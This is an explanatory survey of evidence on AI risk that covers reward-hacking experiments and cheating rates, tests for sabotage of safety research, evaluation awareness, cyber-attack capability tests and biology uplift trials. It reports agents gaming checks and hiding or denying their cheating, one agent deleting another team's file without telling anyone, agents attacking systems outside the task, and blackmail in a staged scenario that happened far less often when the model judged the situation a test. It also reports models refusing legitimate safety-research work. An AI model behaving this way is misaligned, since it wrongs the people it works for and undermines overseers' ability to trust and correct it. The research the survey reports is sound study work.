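The last experiments tested how far cheating would spread. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one that always cheated. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%, or to only 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments because Vaid did not control which agents had a cheating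 neighbour after the start.

The habit was also fairly easy to break. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The experiments did not retrain the models, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. The effect could last longer if developers later trained a model on the accepted cheats, but Vaid did not test this.

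About 80% of the agents ran on one model, all of them did the same kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which nobody planted the cheat. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the program that checked them. The platform stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the false proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. Some agents reported the cheating, according to Vaid, but they had no way to stop it.

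### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates from a reward-hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent tasked with freeing up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

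| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

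Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The margin of error for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost up to the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it has a commercial interest in the subject because it also sells private tests to AI developers.

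How often a model cheats also depends on the task. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Ordinary safety training may therefore prevent cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. Closing loopholes in the test environment cut cheating by nearly 88% without making the models less successful at the tasks. This is encouraging, though the original rate was only about 6.5%.

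Tests of hacking skill give models more opportunities to cheat. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, and some searched the internet for the answer or attacked systems outside the task. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the testers asked. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case. The Institute cautioned that cheating does not show an intention to deceive in the human sense.

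Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and had every run checked. With no warning, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. The sternest warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning, but this may be due to chance, because each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions.

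Cheating on tests matters partly because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test. It also inflates measurements of what models can do. But an agent that takes a shortcut to finish its assigned task is not pursuing a hidden long-term goal, and a model's cheating rate is weak evidence of whether it would pursue one.

### Tests for sabotage of safety research

AI companies use their own models to help with research, including safety research. A misaligned model could deliberately do that work badly and make later models more dangerous. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

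The Institute's team told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company. One task, for example, was to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, the model to be changed was the assistant itself. The assistant sometimes worked with a user and sometimes alone. Another AI model played the users and simulated the computer's responses, and an automatic grader checked for deliberately poor work.

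The team found no confirmed sabotage. The grader flagged a small number of runs, but people who checked a sample of them judged every one to be a false alarm. But Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the work. For example, they objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, or said that an AI system should not help to train itself. Changing the subject of the research from the assistant to another model made no overall difference to how often they refused.

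An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because staff know the work has not been done, but it can still hinder safety research. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help a team member format scenario descriptions for this study, saying it did not want to assist with research involving deception. If many models did this, safety researchers would have to rely on less capable ones or do more of the work by hand.

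The four models are also from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. The study is better evidence about how to run such a test than about the models companies use today.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in an experiment weaker evidence of safety, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. In one version of the blackmail study, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it decided it was a test. The researchers did not control what the model believed, so other differences between the runs might explain part of the gap.

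Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in two ways. First, they counted how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but this result is not very informative because the team could not see its reasoning. The figures are minimum estimates of awareness, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

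Second, the team showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Some transcripts came from the Institute's everyday use of an AI coding assistant, and others came from the simulation. When both involved ordinary tasks, the best model chose correctly 62% of the time, not much better than guessing. But models distinguished the sabotage scenarios from everyday use much more reliably, often because the situations were so sensitive.

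Better simulations can remove obvious signs of a test, such as a fake-looking error message, but the subject is harder to disguise because a test for sabotage must give the model something worth sabotaging. Souly and colleagues reply that a model would be just as suspicious of an equally sensitive task in real life, so its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide. This argument applies to a model that is unsure in both cases, but not to one that waits until it is confident that nobody will catch it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss such a model.

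A model that suspects the scenario is fictional could also look worse than it is, because it may play the role the story seems to call for. A safety test is most useful when the model either believes the scenario is real or would act the same way regardless, and researchers cannot yet establish either with much confidence.

Another worrying sign is a model that reasons about its own training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe this in a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. While reading transcripts of routine tests for Apollo Research, a safety organisation, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions would affect future models, even though nothing in the tasks mentioned training or future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that if it did something misaligned now, training might make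 that behaviour more likely later.

A model would need to reason like this to carry out the deceptive strategy Carlsmith describes. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so this was not deception, but the same reasoning could serve a goal they did not want. Højmark and Newman think the reasoning probably developed from the model's habit, during reinforcement learning, of working out what would earn a reward. They want researchers to study models throughout training, since testing the finished model might be too late.

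### The objection to staged scenarios

Some researchers think it is easy to read too much into experiments on scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares this work to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. When apes produced apt combinations of signs, many psychologists concluded that the animals were using language. Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the video recordings and found that Nim was largely responding to cues from his teachers.

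Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on AI. They object to striking anecdotes in place of measured comparisons, to language that attributes human motives to models, and to experiments without a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Their criticism partly applies to the blackmail study. Its scenario gives the model an affair that is easy to exploit, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction might well continue the plot. But the study is much more than an anecdote, because it includes repeated runs and a harmless version for comparison.

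Models may also pick up cues from text, as Nim did from his teachers. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* quotes the paper on learned cheating, in which Anthropic's researchers found signs that text from earlier alignment papers had influenced the model in some tests. A model that has read about deceptive AI may be imitating the description. This would not make the model safe to use, but it would make the experiment poor evidence that deception arises by itself.

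Vaid's experiments address several of these complaints. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance, changed one feature at a time, and used AI readers that were not told which condition a submission came from. The result depends on whether the program fits the faulty test against the rules, which can be checked without guessing at the model's motives. In the Institute's sabotage study, the team read transcripts that the automatic grader had flagged and threw out the false alarms, which a less careful study might have reported as a low but alarming rate of sabotage.

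The evidence on GLM-5.3 is still closer to the kind Summerfield and colleagues distrust. Højmark and Newman found the reasoning while reading transcripts and describe it as occasional. A controlled follow-up could vary whether the model has reason to think it is in training and measure whether its actions change. If its actions did not change, its remarks about future models would be much less worrying.

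## Tests of AI ability in cyberattack and defence

The harm that a misaligned AI agent, or a criminal using AI, could do depends partly on how well the model can break into computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this skill since 2023. In that time, the best models have gone from struggling with beginners' exercises to taking over a simulated company network that security professionals had designed to be hard to attack.

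### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

The simplest tests are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The model has to exploit a weakness in a small computer system to reach a hidden string of characters, the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the right string or doesn't. AISI rates the difficulty of its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a general technical background up to ten or more years in security. The model tries each puzzle several times, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed.

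Other tests use real software. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser to turn into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts how many of a series of milestones each model reaches, the last of which gives an attacker control of the target. A harder test, FrontierCyber, appears in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. It sets a goal on real software or hardware where nobody has planted a flaw, so the model may need to discover one that nobody knew about, which it can't do by remembering an answer from its training data.

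An attack on an organisation usually takes many steps, so testers also build simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with access to a small company's network of about 20 computers and needs 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. For each model, AISI reports the average number of steps completed and how many attempts reach the end. Each attempt at this range has a limit, usually 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

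AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also puts the puzzles on a common scale by estimating how long an expert would need for each one. AISI uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task it would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scale is inexact because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Just six tasks take eight hours or more. Models also fail at some things that people do quickly, so a 16-minute score doesn't mean that a model can do any task an expert could finish in 16 minutes.

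### Progress from 2025 to December 2026

In 2023 the best models could do apprentice-level tasks, and AISI reports that in 2025 they began to complete some expert-level ones. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold.

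Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens for each. No model could complete any of these puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones.

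| Model and release date | Simulated network | Attempts that fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July 2026) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
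| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six. The average number of steps is a steadier measure, and it was 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in the office-computer part of that network.

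Some people thought that Anthropic had exaggerated how unusual Mythos Preview was. The research group Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), mentions their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. AISI's results partly support them. Even under a tight budget, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest puzzles, and Mythos Preview always solved all six. But if two companies reached this level in the same month, defenders had more reason to worry than if only one had.

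By then the puzzles were too easy to distinguish between the best models, and The Last Ones had few defences. So AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it follows many recommended security practices. Its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models began without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

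AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Given twelve successes out of twelve, the true success rate on this network is very likely above about 75%. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

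The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its previous ranges. This weakens the argument that models only repeat attacks they have read about.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its top rating for cyber ability, "Critical". InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led tests. AISI considers its own results consistent with the rating.

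The same model still often fails on real systems. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of FrontierCyber's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI system.

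AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so there is no matching figure for Claude Fable 5.2. AISI expects to test other companies' models too. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, and the related Mythos 5.1 describes both as the company's strongest released models for cyber tasks, equal to or better than Mythos 5 across its internal tests.

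### Finding flaws in order to repair them

Defenders need to find flaws too, but they also have to repair them without breaking the software. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested both. For the final, in August 2025, organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. Between them, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 repairs for these. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

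The competition provides unusually good evidence about defence because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were and could check the repairs. It also shows that repairing flaws was harder than finding them, since the systems did not repair 11 of the 54 planted flaws they found. The models are now more than a year old, so the results probably understate what such systems could do today.

Outside competitions, Google's AI agent Big Sleep has found flaws in widely used software. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found a serious flaw in the database program SQLite, which the developers fixed before the flaw reached an official release. In July 2025 Google reported that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, previously known only to attackers, after Google's security analysts saw signs that someone was preparing to exploit it. In August 2025 Google released a first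 list of 20 flaws the agent had found in open-source software. These discoveries were real, but we can't tell from a list of successes how many searches failed or how many flaws the agent missed.

More recent models find many more flaws. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited group of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model is for finding flaws and developing fixes within limits that researchers set. It found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that the browser's maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Mozilla began releasing repairs soon afterwards. The model also produced working attacks for 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Working attacks can help defenders prove that a flaw is urgent, but criminals can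 also use them to break in.

Defenders can also search their own networks cheaply. In an AISI experiment, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a cloud-computing system could have reached other users' data. Finding the route cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Test conditions are closer to the defender's situation than to the attacker's. Owners searching their own systems have permission, can try as often as they like, and lose nothing if they set off an alarm. A good score is therefore more direct evidence that a model can help owners find flaws than that it can carry out a real attack. It is much weaker evidence of whether owners will install the repairs in time.

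### What a real attacker would also face

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team ample time to notice the attack. Many organisations have no such team working overnight, so the lack of defenders makes the test less representative of a bank than of a small company.

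The simulation was easier than a well-run network in other ways. AISI turned off some of Windows' built-in protection because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, so the test is stronger evidence that models have improved than of how capable they now are.

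Attackers also face more uncertainty with real targets. Zero Energy was small, with no real users or cloud services, and the models knew exactly what they had to obtain. A real attacker may have to work out which of thousands of computers holds anything valuable, or spend days on a network that has no usable weakness. But real companies, unlike a purpose-built network, often have old, forgotten machines that can make an attack easier.

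Failure has no consequences for a model in these tests. In a real attack, one clumsy step may alert the victim, who can then block the attacker and call the police. But an attacker with many possible victims doesn't need a high success rate. If 100 companies were as weakly defended as The Last Ones, a model that succeeded one time in ten would get into about ten of them.

The tests stop when the model gains control, before any lasting damage, so they cannot measure how well an organisation would cope after a break-in. At the Israeli hospital attacked in 2021, the disruption lasted for weeks. The tests also cannot measure how often criminals succeed, which we have to learn from records of real attacks.

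### How tests can miss what a model can do

Tests with small token budgets can understate a model's ability. AISI limits each puzzle attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates task lengths, to compare old and new models fairly. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a length. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the puzzle limit. On The Last Ones, models were still improving at 100 million tokens, and buying more tokens takes money but no skill. Better supporting software, or a person steering the agent, could also raise the scores. The Zero Energy tests did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

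Refusals can have the same effect, because a model scores zero on a task it declines, even one it could have done. AISI and its US counterpart therefore test closed models with their cyber safeguards off. The Zero Energy results show what GPT-6.2 Astra can do for someone who can use it without those safeguards, such as an OpenAI employee. An ordinary customer would face the safeguards. This difference is much smaller for open-weight models. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a puzzle, but refusals hardly affected its results, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

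Cheating can push scores the other way, so testers have to check how a model succeeded before they count the result.

### How far open-weight models trail

Safeguards on closed models give defenders time to prepare, but only until an open-weight model has the same abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this delay by finding which older closed model an open one matches. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the puzzle result more because it is based on 70 tasks, while the other is based on only a few networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

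Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July 2026 and did better than GLM-5.2. It completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of about five months. It also completed the whole attack once, a little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar delay on another set of long tasks. No publicly tested model could solve any of them at the end of 2025, closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed a few months later.

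The gap between open and closed models looks larger on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 did not reach the final milestone on any of the benchmark's 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra, as reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular thinks open models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack basic security knowledge.

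Open models can also be very cheap. An attempt at The Last Ones that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The NCSC names cheap, capable open models as one reason attackers' costs are falling (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

These comparisons suggest that open-weight models lag closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If that lag holds, an open-weight model with the cyber ability of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because the open models tested so far have matched closed models from before the large jump of April 2026, and AISI does not claim to know whether open models will repeat that jump as quickly.

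## Trials of AI help with dangerous biology

Starting an outbreak takes physical work, unlike a computer break-in, which a model that is good at hacking can attempt alone. High scores on biology questions are therefore only part of the evidence about how much a model could help an attacker. To measure this help, called uplift, researchers run trials in which some people work with AI and others have only the internet.

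AI could enable more people to do harm by giving those with little training a specialist's knowledge. It could also help a skilled team make something more harmful than it could have made alone. Anthropic has a threshold for each risk. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

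Most trials study novices. Skilled teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, as a co-author of one large trial explains in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. Both groups get the same tasks, the same amount of time and internet access, but only one can also use AI. If volunteers chose their own group, the keener or more technical ones might pick AI and do better because of their motivation or skill. The group without AI can search the internet because a model that only repeats what a search engine would quickly find gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

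Assessors then score the work without knowing which group produced it. The result is usually a ratio, such as the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. It comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95% of trials.

The outcome and the time limit determine what a trial measures. Writing a convincing plan in a day doesn't show that a person could carry out any of it, and someone who fails in eight weeks might have succeeded in a year.

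### Plans on paper

Early trials assessed only written plans. In a study published in 2024, the research organisation RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if AI had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in 64% of such trials. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

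Gupta and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a larger planning study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with the model from the start, and another never used it. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise on the second, so the team could measure the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one.

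Specialists scored each plan without knowing which group it came from. They sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public sources only for radiological weapons. Expert-level instructions therefore do not prove uplift, because a novice may be able to find equally good ones elsewhere. The study does not rule out an effect in biology, even though it did not confirm one.

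### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether novices could do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that model the skills needed to produce a virus.

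The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in the tasks. They had to work out which methods to follow and which supplies to request. Seventy-six of the 153 participants could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' automatic safety filters off.

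The main outcome was completing all three core tasks of the process. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was on a core task that 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group completed. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far.

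Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. From week two to week eight, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The heaviest AI users did no better than the rest on the only task where enough people succeeded to allow a comparison.

### What a wide interval rules out

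The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have appeared to help.

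AI may have made a difference even though the trial found no significant one. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They had expected much higher success rates, as had the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed, who predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The ratio of those predictions, 2.25, lies inside the interval, so the trial does not rule it out.

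The trial is much stronger evidence against the 27%. Of the 77 people, 4 succeeded, so the true success rate for similar novices using the same models is very unlikely to be above about 13%. A fourfold improvement also fits the data poorly. The result surprised many experts, and some lowered their estimates of the current risk.

To get a more precise figure, the team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 86% probability that AI helped at all. The best reading of the trial is probably that AI gave a modest benefit. But the team chose this analysis after the low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than one specified in advance.

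Small improvements on each task can produce a larger proportional increase in the chance of completing them all. If someone has a 40% chance of succeeding at each of three independent tasks, their chance of completing all three is about 6%. If AI raised each chance to 50%, their chance of completing all three would about double, to 12.5%. The effect on society also depends on how many people try, which an uplift trial does not measure.

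### Novices who outscored experts

A computer-based trial by the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the odds of a right answer.

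One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to solve problems in laboratory work with viruses. To get a question right, a person or model has to pick every correct statement from a list, so even specialists score low.

| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists without AI | 22.2% |
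| Novices with AI | 27.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone (April 2026) | 57.4% |

The last figure comes from *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR. The test therefore no longer gives any reason to think that models know less than experts.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Ten people did most of the written tasks, alternating between AI and no AI instead of following a random order, and a few found some of the questions online. But these flaws seem too small to explain a gap of this size, and the interval is too far above 1 for chance to be a plausible explanation.

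The novices did not get the full benefit of the models, which often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On one set, the internet group scored slightly higher than the AI group (58% against 53%). Everyone working on that set had received the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues think turned the task from finding information into interpreting it. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other sets came from finding the right information, and good references might have provided some of that benefit.

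### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials used models from about the same period, so newer AI cannot explain the difference. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site compares doing well on a written test to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't prove that someone can drive. On a written test, novices are given the problem and are finished once they answer. In a laboratory, they have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to help, and recognise a bad answer. Then they have to carry out the advice by hand, and may wait days to learn whether it worked.

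An earlier pilot also tested practical skill, comparing complete beginners who used ChatGPT o1 with others who had only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that the pilot was too small for a statistically significant result.

A lack of practised skill is only part of the explanation, because the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat logs and notebooks from Active Site's trial. They focused on a core task in which participants first had to choose supplies from a list, which they could do entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people with AI requested the right supplies but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the physical work.

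But the notebooks showed that many people had requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong supplies and another four used the right supplies with the wrong method. The other 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. This rate may overstate how easy the physical work was, since people who chose correctly were probably more able or more careful than the others.

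The results on individual tasks support the same conclusion. AI made the biggest difference on a core task that Active Site had expected to be hard because it depends on practised skill, but more than half of the internet group completed it anyway. AI gave no visible advantage on the task where people had to choose their supplies, with 16% of the AI group and 18% of the internet group completing it.

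Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but nobody can tell from old chat logs how much more, and better advice would not help a participant who spoils a sample.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that society should not rely on would-be attackers being bad at laboratory work, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is relevant expertise but not a measurement. Active Site's trial is evidence against their argument, because about 94% of novices failed even with a working laboratory and free supplies. But a determined person could practise for longer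 than the trial's eight weeks, so inexperience probably delays such people more reliably than it stops them.

Active Site's trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But the trial may understate how much AI can help a more skilful user. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

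### Trials with 2026 models

The developers' trials of 2026 models are smaller and test only written work. In one trial by Anthropic, participants wrote detailed laboratory plans for a virology task, and specialists counted the errors serious enough to make a plan fail. Plans written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. Nobody produced a complete plan. A plan with four critical errors is still likely to fail, since any one of them can ruin the work.

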